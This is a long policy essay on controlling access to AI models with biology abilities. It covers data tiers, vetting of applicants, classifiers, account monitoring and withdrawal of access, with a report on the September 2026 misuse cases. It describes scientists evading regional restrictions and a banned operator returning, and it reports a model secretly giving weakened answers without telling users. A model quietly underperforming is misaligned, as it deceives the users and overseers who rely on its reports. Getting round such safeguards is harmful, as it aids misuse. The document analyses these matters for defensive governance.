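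At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would bring their code to the data, run it on isolated computers and take away only results that had passed a check. England's OpenSAFELY already lets researchers study health records this way. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that existing environments have not handled large AI training runs, which would need much more computing power.

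These environments would also limit how developers could release their models. Bloomfield and colleagues want to prohibit researchers from exporting the raw weights of models trained on highly hazardous data, so restricting the data in this way would prevent developers from offering those models as open downloads.

Under one proposal, an independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules for pathogen data in the United States. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and anyone who disagreed could appeal. The rules would cover privately funded research as well as government grants. Congress would pay for a shared secure computing platform, because small laboratories could not afford to build their own.

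The case for controlling data is that new data is hard to produce. Computing power and code are increasingly easy to get, but measuring how hundreds of viral variants behave still takes specialists, laboratories and time. Epoch AI likewise thinks that progress in biological AI depends more on data than on computing. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies expected biological tools to keep learning from large datasets. This reliance on data gives whoever produces new data some control over which models other people can build.

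However, the controls would apply only to new data. Viral sequences are already in public databases, and 38 of the models in Epoch AI's catalogue were trained on a single database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. The proposal should therefore help most at levels 3 and 4, where the valuable information comes from experiments nobody has done yet. Even there, it assumes that models need experimental data to learn dangerous properties, an assumption Bloomfield and colleagues say still needs testing. Several models already predict the fitness of viral variants from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, restricting experimental results will matter less.

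An outbreak would be the hardest test of the proposed data access controls. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia academic who broadly supports the proposal, argues that levels 3 and 4 might have covered much of the early research on how the virus enters cells and evades antibodies. The post notes that Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March 2020. The proposal includes an exception for outbreaks, but somebody would have had to invoke it in January 2020, when few people knew how far the virus would spread. An exception that starts automatically when health authorities report a new disease, and that a panel can later end, would solve most of this problem.

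### Careers, costs and competitors

Academic scientists have good reasons to publish everything. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an earlier post by the same Virginia academic, describes how promotion committees took years to start rewarding open code and weights. Most would still not consider a restricted release a comparable achievement. Many journals and funders also require researchers to share their data and tools. A young scientist who hosts a model instead of publishing it could lose a paper and credit towards a permanent job.

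Journals can make exceptions. When Microsoft researchers published a study in Science on weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders, they put the most sensitive data and tools under tiered access, run with a biosecurity nonprofit. Reviewers can also examine a full model in confidence. These arrangements are still unusual, and a scientist cannot count on one. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* (Aveggio, Carter and colleagues, 2026) calls for funders and publishers to set the norms for tiered access to data, which seems right because they control the rewards for research. If only tools at levels 3 and 4 needed restrictions, relatively few scientists would be affected, but they would need credit for the restricted release.

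Money is a more immediate obstacle to hosted access. An academic laboratory can publish weights on a free website and do nothing more. To host the same model, it has to pay for computing and legal advice, maintain the software and check applicants, possibly for years after the student who built the model has left. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and pay for shared platforms that host models and check applicants for many laboratories.

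The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to a shared hosting platform for its own tools. Commercial services already host biology tools for paying customers, so the technology is familiar. Trust may be harder to establish. Some foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government, and one of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that researchers might withhold their names for fear of losing funding or facing intimidation. Until shared platforms exist, requiring every risky tool to be hosted would mostly favour companies and large institutes.

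The most serious objection is that an equivalent open model may soon appear anyway. The best open-weight language models are Chinese and only months behind the leading closed ones. CFG's *Beyond the binary* describes open models as rapidly closing the gap. Chinese language models have also had weaker safeguards. BlueDot's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) reported that they complied with 94% of malicious requests at the time, compared with 8% for US models.

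Hosting a general language model instead of releasing its weights delays attackers by months, and only governments acting together could make that delay much longer. If a rival is likely to publish something similar next year, it makes sense to plan for a short restricted period. Publishing today could still do harm, because it would give an attacker the capability a year earlier.

Specialist tools may stay ahead for longer if they depend on unpublished experiments. But their developers are harder to coordinate, since the 57 tools in the risk index came from 24 countries. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents may increasingly be able to restore abilities that a developer removed, or approximate a restricted tool using published papers, documentation and public datasets.

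A developer can decide what to release by comparing its model with what is already public, including what an agent could build from the developer's own paper. If an open tool already does the dangerous task equally well, there is little reason to withhold the weights. If none does, and the model's advantage comes from private data, the developer should host the model, withhold the data and leave out of the paper any details that would let others recreate either one. It can repeat the comparison every few months and publish the weights once they would add little to the danger.

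## Deciding who may use the restricted model

A developer that hosts a restricted model has to find out who each applicant is, which institution supports them, what they plan to do, and how the institution controls its own staff. It also has to decide when each applicant's access should end. Scientists already go through some of this vetting elsewhere. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, requires an institutional email address and agreement to its terms of use, and companies that make DNA to order check their customers.

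### What an applicant has to show

Carter and Butchello modelled their checks for biological AI tools on those of the DNA companies. They matched the checks to their four risk levels, and each level includes the checks from the level below.

| Risk level of the tool | Checks added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1, very low | None |
| 2, low | An automated check of an email address or phone number, and a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools |
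| 3, medium | A phone call, video call or government ID; signs of scientific work, such as publications, conferences or an employer with a relevant mission; a training module on preventing misuse, if one exists |
| 4, high | Plans for a specific project, backed by grant documents, evidence of institutional support or oversight, or a second person at the institution who knows the plans |

These checks apply to someone who wants a copy of the full model. Hosting lowers the requirements by one level, so a scientist who wants to use a hosted level 4 tool would have to prove their identity and show some scientific work, but would not need grant documents.

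An email check takes seconds and mainly keeps out bots. Government ID makes it harder to apply under someone else's name, but doesn't show what the person intends to do. A project plan gives more evidence of intent. It is also useful after admission, because a developer can only notice that a customer has strayed from its approved purpose if somebody wrote that purpose down precisely. A reviewer can compare an account's activity with "designing a more stable surface protein for a bird flu vaccine", whereas "vaccine research" would cover almost anything.

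DNA companies go further than Carter and Butchello's highest level of checks. When an order resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, they often ask for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer, who is responsible for laboratory safety. Carter and Butchello use lighter checks because an AI tool supplies no physical material. That reasoning is less convincing for a general model that can also plan an experiment and troubleshoot it. Asking for the officer's signature would take little effort and would provide some of the proof of biosafety standards that GovAI wants developers to require.

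Permission should also have an end date. Access could lapse on the day the user's grant or research contract ends, unless the institution renews that access. Otherwise, people could keep access after they change jobs or their projects change direction, without anyone telling the developer.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI admits organisations to GPT-Rosalind, and each organisation decides which of its staff may use the model. Under the terms OpenAI published with version 5.5 in June 2026, an organisation must show that it does legitimate research with a public benefit, has strong governance and safety oversight, and can control access with enterprise-grade security. OpenAI also considers whether the proposed use is credible. It verifies that non-government applicants are real businesses and runs compliance screening on them, partly to exclude anyone it could not hold to account. Selected government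 bodies working on biodefence or public health have a separate route.

An approved customer must limit the model to staff with a legitimate need for it and give each of them no more access than their work requires. It must also onboard new users properly, guard against misuse by insiders, and remove people who no longer need the model. If a customer neglects these duties or changes its project or its users, OpenAI can ask for information, require fixes, or narrow or end the customer's access. The June terms set no expiry date for approvals.

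Choosing who gets access matters more for GPT-Rosalind than for most models because OpenAI trained it to stop refusing advanced biology questions and chose not to run the automated monitors that block unsafe answers from its flagship models in real time. GPT-Rosalind still refuses weapons requests, and OpenAI looks for misuse afterwards, but the company calls trusted access the primary safeguard.

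There is a reasonable argument for not interrupting approved users with a filter. People who design vaccines or study infections routinely ask about dangerous pathogens, and blocking their questions would defeat the purpose of admitting them. But an attacker who gets through admission, or steals an approved account, also gets answers immediately, and OpenAI finds out later or not at all.

OpenAI has also tried a less drastic design, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. It offers selected institutions a less restricted version of OpenAI's services, which gives more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still blocks output associated with weapons or other acute risks. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety, security and intended use. The institution must already have a service agreement with OpenAI and must request an application from its account representative.

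Keeping a narrow block on the most dangerous output looks like the better default. It should rarely get in the way of honest work, and it gives the developer a second chance to stop an attacker admitted by mistake.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted users access to Mythos. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the company had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. At the time, R&D World described the programme as invitation-only and open to selected US organisations. By December, Anthropic was inviting life science researchers to apply.

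Participants can ask Mythos the research questions that the public model, Fable, passes to a weaker Opus model. Anthropic described the June version of the programme as access without the biology and chemistry safeguards. In September, it described the programme as having "safeguards designed for professional research and development", with all its other safeguards still in place. If the new wording reflects a real change, Anthropic now relies less on vetting alone than OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind.

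Anthropic has also reduced the number of people who need to apply. Its newer biology safeguards interrupt harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often than the ones Fable 5 launched with. A student or a patient can therefore usually get an answer from the public model, though a professional with a research question still gets an answer from Opus instead.

Under its programme, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos conversations for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. This could deter a drug company with unpublished results to protect. Anthropic plans to let business customers store their prompts and answers on their own systems, where automated monitoring would still run. The customer would then normally do any human review. A company that wants to catch a rogue employee has good reason to do that review well, but the arrangement would offer little protection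 if its managers were misusing the model.

| | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | OpenAI's special access programme | Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get in | Organisations with a legitimate mission, good governance and strong security | Selected institutions with an OpenAI service agreement | Vetted life scientists; at first only invited US organisations |
| What it unlocks | Advanced biology answers that GPT-5.5 may refuse | More detailed answers on dual-use topics | Mythos's answers to research questions that Fable passes to Opus |
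| What stands in an attacker's way after admission | Trained refusals of weapons requests, but no real-time blocking | Blocks on output linked to weapons and other acute risks | Safeguards designed for professional research, and all non-biology safeguards |
| Checks on later use | Automated classifiers, account signals and some specialist review | Monitoring for abuse | 30-day data retention for safety monitoring |

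According to Carter and Butchello, Google DeepMind's terms for downloading AlphaFold 3 are much simpler and require only a noncommercial affiliation. This requirement helps protect Google's commercial interests, but an affiliation is weak evidence of whether someone will misuse the model.

### How many honest scientists a good check turns away

Very few applicants to any of these programmes are likely to mean harm, so even an accurate check will reject far more honest scientists than attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 people apply and 10 of them mean harm. If the developer's check rejects 90% of the attackers and 5% of everyone else, it will stop nine attackers, admit one, and reject about 1,000 honest scientists.

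More than 99% of the rejected applicants are honest, so a developer should not treat a rejection as evidence against anyone. The check still reduces the share of attackers from one in 2,000 applicants to about one in 19,000 of the people admitted.

The developer can change these results by arranging the checks differently.

| Invented arrangement | Honest scientists rejected | Attackers admitted, on average |
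|---|---|---|
| One check for everyone | 1,000 | 1 |
| Two separate checks, and applicants must pass both | 1,950 | 0.1 |
| One check, then a person reviews every rejection | 100 | 1.9 |
| The check applies only to the 2,000 people who want the riskiest functions | 100 | 1 |

In the third arrangement, the reviewer reverses 90% of the wrongful rejections but also admits 10% of the attackers the check had caught. About 900 more scientists get access, and the expected number of attackers admitted nearly doubles. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage an admitted attacker could do, which is another reason to keep some blocks in place after admission.

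The fourth arrangement looks best, but it assumes that all ten attackers want the riskiest functions and that the rest of the model is fairly safe without a strict check. If both assumptions hold, the developer rejects a tenth as many honest people and catches just as many attackers. Anthropic already divides its cyber programme in a similar way, with three tiers so that security teams can apply for the one that suits their work (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

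The harm from a wrongful rejection depends on what the scientist can use instead. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on one test of scientific research tasks and the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and attributed the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. This small average difference suggests that most rejected scientists lose little by using Fable instead. It is much weaker evidence about virologists, because their questions are the most likely to trigger the safeguards.

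No developer knows how often it rejects legitimate applicants or approves attackers. A developer could estimate the share of rejections that were wrong by having an experienced biologist review a random sample of rejected applications. Approved attackers are harder to count because a careful one leaves no trace, but the developer could hire testers to apply with false identities and invented projects and see how many are approved.

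### Attackers who pass the checks

The second arrangement in the table admits only 0.1 attackers because it assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. But a virologist who intends harm and has a real post and a real grant would pass an identity check, a publication check and a project check. Adding more such checks would reject more honest people without stopping this insider. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic has already blocked working scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), none of the biology cases involved Fable or Mythos.

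Colleagues are better placed than a developer to notice an insider misusing the model, because they know which experiments the group is supposed to be doing and may see that someone is working on something else. This is a good argument for OpenAI's approach of approving organisations and making them responsible for their staff.

Approving organisations also takes less of the developer's time. If the 20,000 hypothetical applicants worked at 200 institutions, the developer could spend ten hours reviewing each institution and finish in 2,000 hours. Spending ten minutes on each person would take more than 3,300 hours and reveal much less. But approving organisations makes the developer depend on lists of users that the institutions write. If a university lists 500 people when only 20 need the model, it gives access to 480 extra people who could misuse it or have their credentials stolen. Developers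 should ask how many people will have access and why, and check the list again at renewal.

Even perfect vetting cannot prevent misuse through a stolen account, because the person using the model is no longer the one who was approved. Fake accounts are already a problem on ordinary services, where Anthropic describes rivals using thousands of them to copy a model's abilities. Business checks make it difficult to create fake accounts in bulk on a trusted access programme, so stealing a real one becomes more attractive. The security duties in OpenAI's terms address this risk, particularly the requirements to use strong identity controls and remove access for people who leave. A developer could also require a physical security key at each login, so that a stolen password alone would not give access.

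No check in Carter and Butchello's table would reliably catch a state weapons programme that applied through a genuine research institute. The developer would need information from governments or would have to notice later that the institute's work did not match its application.

### Honest scientists who fail them

Evidence that reassures a developer tends to favour applicants who already have advantages. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy are often biased towards established, well-funded institutions and against newer, poorer or unconventional ones, especially in the Global South. For example, a young biologist at a small hospital laboratory may have no publications, no grant in their own name and only a free email account.

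Informal vetting can be even more selective. Carter and Butchello describe a small foundation that shares biological datasets with partners who request access by email. The foundation has worked mainly with people it already knew, so it has not needed a formal process. This approach is quick and probably quite safe, but a stranger with an equally good project has no obvious way to get access.

Some companies' requirements exclude small applicants before anyone looks at their science. Enterprise-grade security is expensive, and a two-person start-up is unlikely to have an account representative at OpenAI. Anthropic's cyber programme is more open to small applicants. Anthropic says subscribers on its individual and small-team plans can apply for one of the programme's three tiers, Defense Access, while business customers can apply for any of them.

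Carter and Butchello recommend criteria that are public, consistent and flexible enough to suit different circumstances. At level 3, for instance, an applicant without publications could offer a reasonable explanation of their work instead. One of their interviewees wanted a person, not just an automated system, to judge such cases. A person can, for example, telephone an applicant's hospital laboratory and ask what it does. Flexibility also makes it easier for a good liar to gain access, so it makes most sense for hosted models, where the developer can start a new user with limited access and watch how they use it.

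A funder or research network could also vouch for its grantees or members. Carter and Butchello suggest that a platform serving such a community could treat membership or sponsorship as evidence that a user is legitimate. A vaccine funder that has visited a laboratory in Ghana and read its plans knows more about it than a reviewer in San Francisco could learn from the laboratory's website.

Cost can exclude people who would pass every check. One participant in Carter and Butchello's project called for free or cheap access for all legitimate users. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 scientists around the world a year of free or discounted Claude subscriptions. These subscriptions make the public models cheaper but do not replace verification, so a scientist whose questions Fable diverts would still have to apply for Mythos.

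Country restrictions exclude the most people. GPT-Rosalind was open only to US organisations for its first weeks. After the US government's order took Mythos 5 offline, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. Mythos 5.1 also started with US organisations only, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

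A short domestic phase has some justification, because a US company can verify a US laboratory more easily and US authorities can investigate it if something goes wrong. But if 8,000 of the 20,000 hypothetical applicants worked abroad, a US-only rule would exclude about eight times as many honest scientists as the check does, without stopping any attacker in the US. It could also keep the model from laboratories close to the next outbreak. A developer that begins in one country should state in advance its conditions for admitting others, such as having a partner government that can confirm which laboratories are genuine.

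### Refusals without an appeal

When a company wrongly rejects an applicant or withdraws access, the applicant may have nobody else to ask. OpenAI's published terms for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 describe how the company can revoke access but include no procedure for contesting the decision. The rules for Anthropic's AI for Science programme, which gives researchers free credits, include a biosecurity assessment and make all judging decisions "final and binding". Such a rule is normal for a prize or a gift but would be harder to defend for a model that a scientist cannot replace.

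Companies can also grant access too freely. Gounder (2026) noted in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic had blocked the scientists voluntarily and that no legal safeguards protect against such use. A company that needs revenue could accept a large customer with weak security and turn away a small one with good security.

Anthropic has a further conflict of interest because it now develops drugs itself, and some applicants for its best biology model may be competitors. There is no evidence that this has affected any decision, but a rejected drug company would have reason to wonder whether it had. The US government's involvement in the programme does not remove this doubt, because Anthropic has not explained what part the government plays in choosing participants.

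An appeal process could be simple. The company could tell applicants which requirement they failed, let them send more evidence, and have someone who did not make the original decision review the case by a fixed deadline. It should not reveal exactly which signal raised suspicion, since an attacker could use that to write a better application. A message such as "We could not confirm that your institution oversees this project" would show an honest scientist what to send while revealing very little to an attacker.

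A second reviewer inside the company would correct many ordinary mistakes but would have the same employer and commercial interests as the first. For disputed cases, developers could pay for a small outside panel with experts in biology and security, or governments could set up a shared national vetting service. Either could also review a sample of approvals, because applicants who were approved too easily have no reason to appeal.

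## Blocking, monitoring and withdrawing access

Scientists who fail a developer's checks, or never apply, can still use the public tier. The developer knows almost nothing about most users of this tier, so it uses several layers of protection. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers on requests and answers, passes flagged requests to a weaker model, and has staff review suspicious accounts.

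### What each layer costs honest users

During training, the developer rewards the model for declining dangerous requests, so that it later declines them without any extra software. But the model can judge a request only from the conversation, so it may refuse a virologist's legitimate question or fully answer an attacker who jailbreaks it.

A classifier runs separately from the model, so a trick that works on one does not necessarily work on the other. On Anthropic's Fable models, classifiers check every request and can cut off an answer partway through. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that they check everything the model reads, including saved memories, search results and attached files. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a long report, a single page about viruses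 could cause the answer to be blocked.

Most blocked Fable requests go to an Opus model instead, which is usually better for the user than a refusal. But in Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the original message may trigger the block again after the switch. Programmers using Fable through the API get no substitute answer unless they have set one up. Customers can also pay twice, because Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before Fable has written anything, and then for Opus's answer. The company says that charging for these blocked requests disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with the fewest false alarms.

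Switching models also makes research harder to reproduce. The consultancy IntuitionLabs considers it a central question for life-science companies whether the same prompt reliably gets the same class of answer. A laboratory that runs a thousand analyses needs to record which model did each one, or it may mistake a difference between models for a difference between samples.

Fable's users can at least keep such a record, because Anthropic tells them when a biology request goes to Opus. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fable gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about AI development without notifying the user, which critics considered a breach of trust. Anthropic now lists these among the requests that visibly switch models. Secretly weakened answers would be worse in medicine, where someone might act on them.

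Reviewing accounts reduces users' privacy somewhat, but it can reveal a pattern that no single request would show. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported in 2025 that Anthropic removes users who persistently try to jailbreak its models. By then the company was also paying outside firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked login details.

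### How Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology blocks

Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, knowing that most of the users it blocked would be harmless. Its tests indicated that the model could give "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon, and the company was worried about state weapons programmes as well as individuals. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the public release by weeks or months.

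A precise classifier is hard to build because dangerous and useful work can look the same. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against, and one common blood pressure drug came from research on snake venom. Anthropic therefore added a safety margin, which consists of questions that are probably harmless but that the classifier still blocks. At launch, the margin covered most of biology.

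In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) called the overblocking a running joke among users and reported that some harmless sessions had stopped in the middle of a task. Cremieux argued in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that the blocks held back useful science and that Anthropic's warnings invited harsh regulation. He wrote that if every new model had to carry the same blocks, people would be unable to ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework.

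Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Overblocking can also weaken security if both honest users and attackers move to a rival with fewer safeguards.

In early August, two months after the launch, Anthropic narrowed the blocks. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology questions went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Fable now answers most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework, and gives doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks. It still sends questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus. Anthropic acknowledged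 that this leaves Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

If the tests resembled ordinary use, about 85 of every 100 biology blocks at launch stopped questions that the new classifier lets through. This largely confirms the complaints about overblocking. The new classifier does much less to address Cremieux's concern about science, because drug designers are still waiting for trusted access.

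Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gave no comparable figure for how often it fails to. A developer can reduce false alarms by blocking less, so a lower false-alarm rate is an improvement only if the rate of misses has not risen much. Developers should measure both rates before loosening a safeguard, and show them to an outside evaluator if they would rather not publish them.

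Starting with broad blocks was still a reasonable choice, because Anthropic could loosen them later.

### What the threat report of September 2026 found

Anthropic disclosed five biology cases on 10 September. All the users were working scientists in regions where it does not offer its service, and all had got past its restrictions. Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

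| Research | What Claude did | What the biology safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, in work planned for a military institute | Later helped edit write-ups of the research | Blocked the grant application that exposed the case |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped plan studies, analyse data and edit text over several weeks | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
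| How pox viruses evade the immune system | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| A catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them, in a state-supported programme | Helped build both | Mostly allowed it, by design |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the design and the progress reports | Mostly allowed it, by design |

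In the first case, the classifier had already blocked the dangerous request. Anthropic investigated further because the grant application mentioned a military institute, and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Without that review, it would have known only about the one blocked application.

Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but this had only a limited effect. The operator returned within days and began sending biology questions to a more permissive competitor, and the virus research continued.

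Anthropic treats the bird flu case as a partial success because its safeguards kept the researcher away from the stronger models and the help was mostly clerical. The pox virus case is less reassuring because Opus 5, the model that drafted the application, also answers when Fable's biology classifiers fire. Passing a request to a weaker model protects the public only if that model is weak enough or has good enough safeguards of its own. Upgrading the substitute improves the answers for attackers as well as honest users, so the developer has to test it again after each upgrade.

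The work on venoms and toxins went ahead because Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, and these users were specialists studying new molecules, some of which might become painkillers. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can allow the benefits of such research and also prevent the harm, because it cannot reliably identify the user's intent.

Even the user may not know the purpose of the work. In the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether the virus research "was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who read the report before publication, went further than the published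 evidence when he called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI.

Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. It wrote that most were ordinary civilian science and that only some had notable dual-use potential. KEYT, a US television station, overstated this finding by describing all the efforts as involving potentially concerning activity. The search covered a selected group of users, so it cannot be used to estimate the rate of misuse among Claude's users in general.

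The cases are good evidence that scientists in state-supported programmes want American AI models badly enough to evade restrictions, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous their use of the models is. Anthropic could read what the users typed, but it could not tell what they did in the laboratory, how far they would have got without Claude, what they asked other companies' models, or how many other users it failed to notice.

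In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its rules on location. A scientist in a supported country might have done the same research without breaking any rule. The report therefore leaves open what a developer should do about an identifiable, legally registered customer whose biology research is worrying but whose intent is unclear.

Anthropic argued that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer advanced biology abilities. The cases show why a developer needs to know the institution behind a request. But the bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context, and might have passed most checks apart from the one on location. A trusted access programme would need to keep monitoring users after admitting them to catch someone like that.

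### Privacy and trade secrets

Reviewing an account requires a record of what its user did, but many business customers had contracts under which Anthropic kept none. On 9 June the company ended that arrangement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and required records to be stored for 30 days. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee viewed it. Anthropic said nothing changed for individual subscribers because it already kept their conversations.

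Research firms have more reason than most to object to data retention, because a few weeks of prompts could reveal which disease a company is working on, which molecules have failed and what it has not yet patented. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement in September after business customers pushed back. Its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, leaves the records with the customer. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

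Customers who use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards have to provide their own staff to review alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A large drug company can probably manage that. A start-up with six scientists may have nobody who is both qualified to judge an alert and independent of the project that caused it.

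The changeover also created a gap in monitoring. Anthropic planned to phase in the system from the autumn, and until then it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no records kept. Classifiers could still block a request as it arrived, but nobody could review an account's history after a warning.

Even where records exist, a 30-day retention period is short because research projects last months or years. A developer could delete the text after 30 days but keep a count of how often each account triggered each type of alert. The count would show a gradual change in someone's work without storing any trade secrets.

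A developer could reasonably ask customers of its restricted biology models to accept independent review of any serious alert they have not explained within a few days. The reviewer, bound by confidentiality, would read the flagged passages and tell the developer only whether to continue access. Firms that find this unacceptable could still use the public tier.

### Narrowing or withdrawing access

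A developer should decide before launch which signals will lead it to restrict access and who can give the order. One workable plan, from the mildest step to the most drastic, would be:

| Signal | First response | Who decides | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request in a blocked area | Pass it to a weaker model | Classifier | Seconds |
| Repeated blocks, or work that does not match the approved project | Switch off the riskiest functions for that account and ask for an explanation | Reviewer trained in biology | Within a day |
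| A false identity, a stolen account or deliberate evasion | Suspend the account and any linked to it, and preserve the records | Security team | Within hours |
| A jailbreak that other people could repeat | Broaden the classifier for everyone | Senior safety officer on call | Within hours |
| Evidence that the model is more dangerous than tests suggested | Block biology on the public tier, then consider returning the whole model to trusted access | Senior safety officer, after informing outside evaluators | Blocks within hours, the wider decision within days |

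The cases in the second row need the most care, because most of them will involve honest people. A scientist whose project has changed direction may have forgotten to tell anyone. Switching off only a few functions lets the rest of the laboratory keep working while the reviewer asks about the change.

The senior officer should not report to anyone responsible for sales. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's April 2026 safety documentation, describes a Responsible Scaling Officer who determines a model's risk after capability tests and internal feedback. One authorised person should be able to narrow access alone, since a mistaken restriction can be lifted the next morning. Widening access again should require two people, because the harm from doing so too early may be permanent.

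Developers can reverse most of these steps. After a US government order took Fable 5 offline in June, Anthropic restored it by 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak behind the order in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). However, a ban does not erase the answers a user has saved, and it may not keep the user out, as the platform operator's quick return shows. The security team should expect banned users to come back and should keep looking for them.

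A developer that bans a user needs to tell other developers first, because the user's obvious next step is to try a competitor. In the mosquito-borne virus case, Anthropic shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities. The public learned of the case in September, about four months after the May investigation. A delay like that is acceptable while an investigation is under way, and Anthropic was fair to withhold the scientists' names given how little it knew about their intentions.

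A developer should also notify the customer's institution, usually through its biosafety officer, unless the institution itself is under suspicion. The officer can find out in an afternoon whether an experiment has approval, which the developer may never be able to determine from prompts.

Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US Congress, objected that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", as Common Dreams reported. Outsiders could better judge how well a developer does this if it regularly published how many accounts it reviewed, how many it suspended, how long each decision took and how many suspensions it later reversed. The number of reversals matters most to scientists, who otherwise cannot know how often the developer suspends honest users by mistake.

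## How the procedure differs in chemistry

Leading companies usually treat biology and chemistry as one category, so a chemist faces similar blocks and vetting to a virologist. Fable 5's launch safeguards, for example, covered both. But chemical weapons differ from biological ones in how much harm they can do and how people get the materials, so some precautions can be lighter in chemistry, while testing needs more work.

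### A smaller worst case, but a nearer threat

Because a chemical, unlike a pathogen, does not copy itself, the harm it can do depends on how much of it someone makes or steals and then releases, although some chemicals are dangerous in tiny doses. A severe pandemic can kill millions of people, while the worst industrial accident on record, at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, killed thousands.

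This greatly changes the break-even calculation. In the earlier invented example, where a catastrophe killed 10 million people, opening the model was worthwhile only if it caused fewer than one catastrophe every 10,000 years. If a catastrophe killed 1,000 people instead, the break-even point would be one every year. Smaller poisonings are more likely and would also count, but the case for wide access is still much stronger in chemistry than in biology.

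The threat is more immediate in chemistry because people have already carried out chemical attacks. Attackers in Iraq and Syria used industrial chemicals with civilian uses, so they did not have to design any. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own production plant, killed more than a dozen people in a nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A reader commenting on *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, an essay by a chemist who works on AI evaluation, blamed the limited success of such attempts on bad ideas and practical laboratory problems. The reader worried that AI could help attackers with both, and was more concerned about targeted poisonings than mass attacks.

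Amazon's study of attack planning had a separate chemistry group of 137 people, who had taken at least one college-level course in the subject but had no degree in it. Gupta and colleagues found no material improvement in the technical quality of the participants' plans. The model came closer to the threshold on operational aspects, such as avoiding detection, when participants used it to revise a plan they already had. A classifier that flags only questions about making a substance could miss that kind of help.

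Experts rated 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans as containing expert-level instruction, compared with 19% of the biological ones. Their lowest average estimate of the chance of at least 100 casualties was 11% for a chemical plan and 2.6% for a biological one. Those estimates apply to whole plans, so they don't show how much the model contributed.

### Controls on the materials

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons in 193 countries. It covers any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for a prohibited purpose, including one that nobody has invented yet. For inspections, it relies on three lists called schedules, which include precursors, the ingredients from which people make other chemicals:

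- Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons and close precursors with little or no peaceful use.
- Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry also makes in large quantities.

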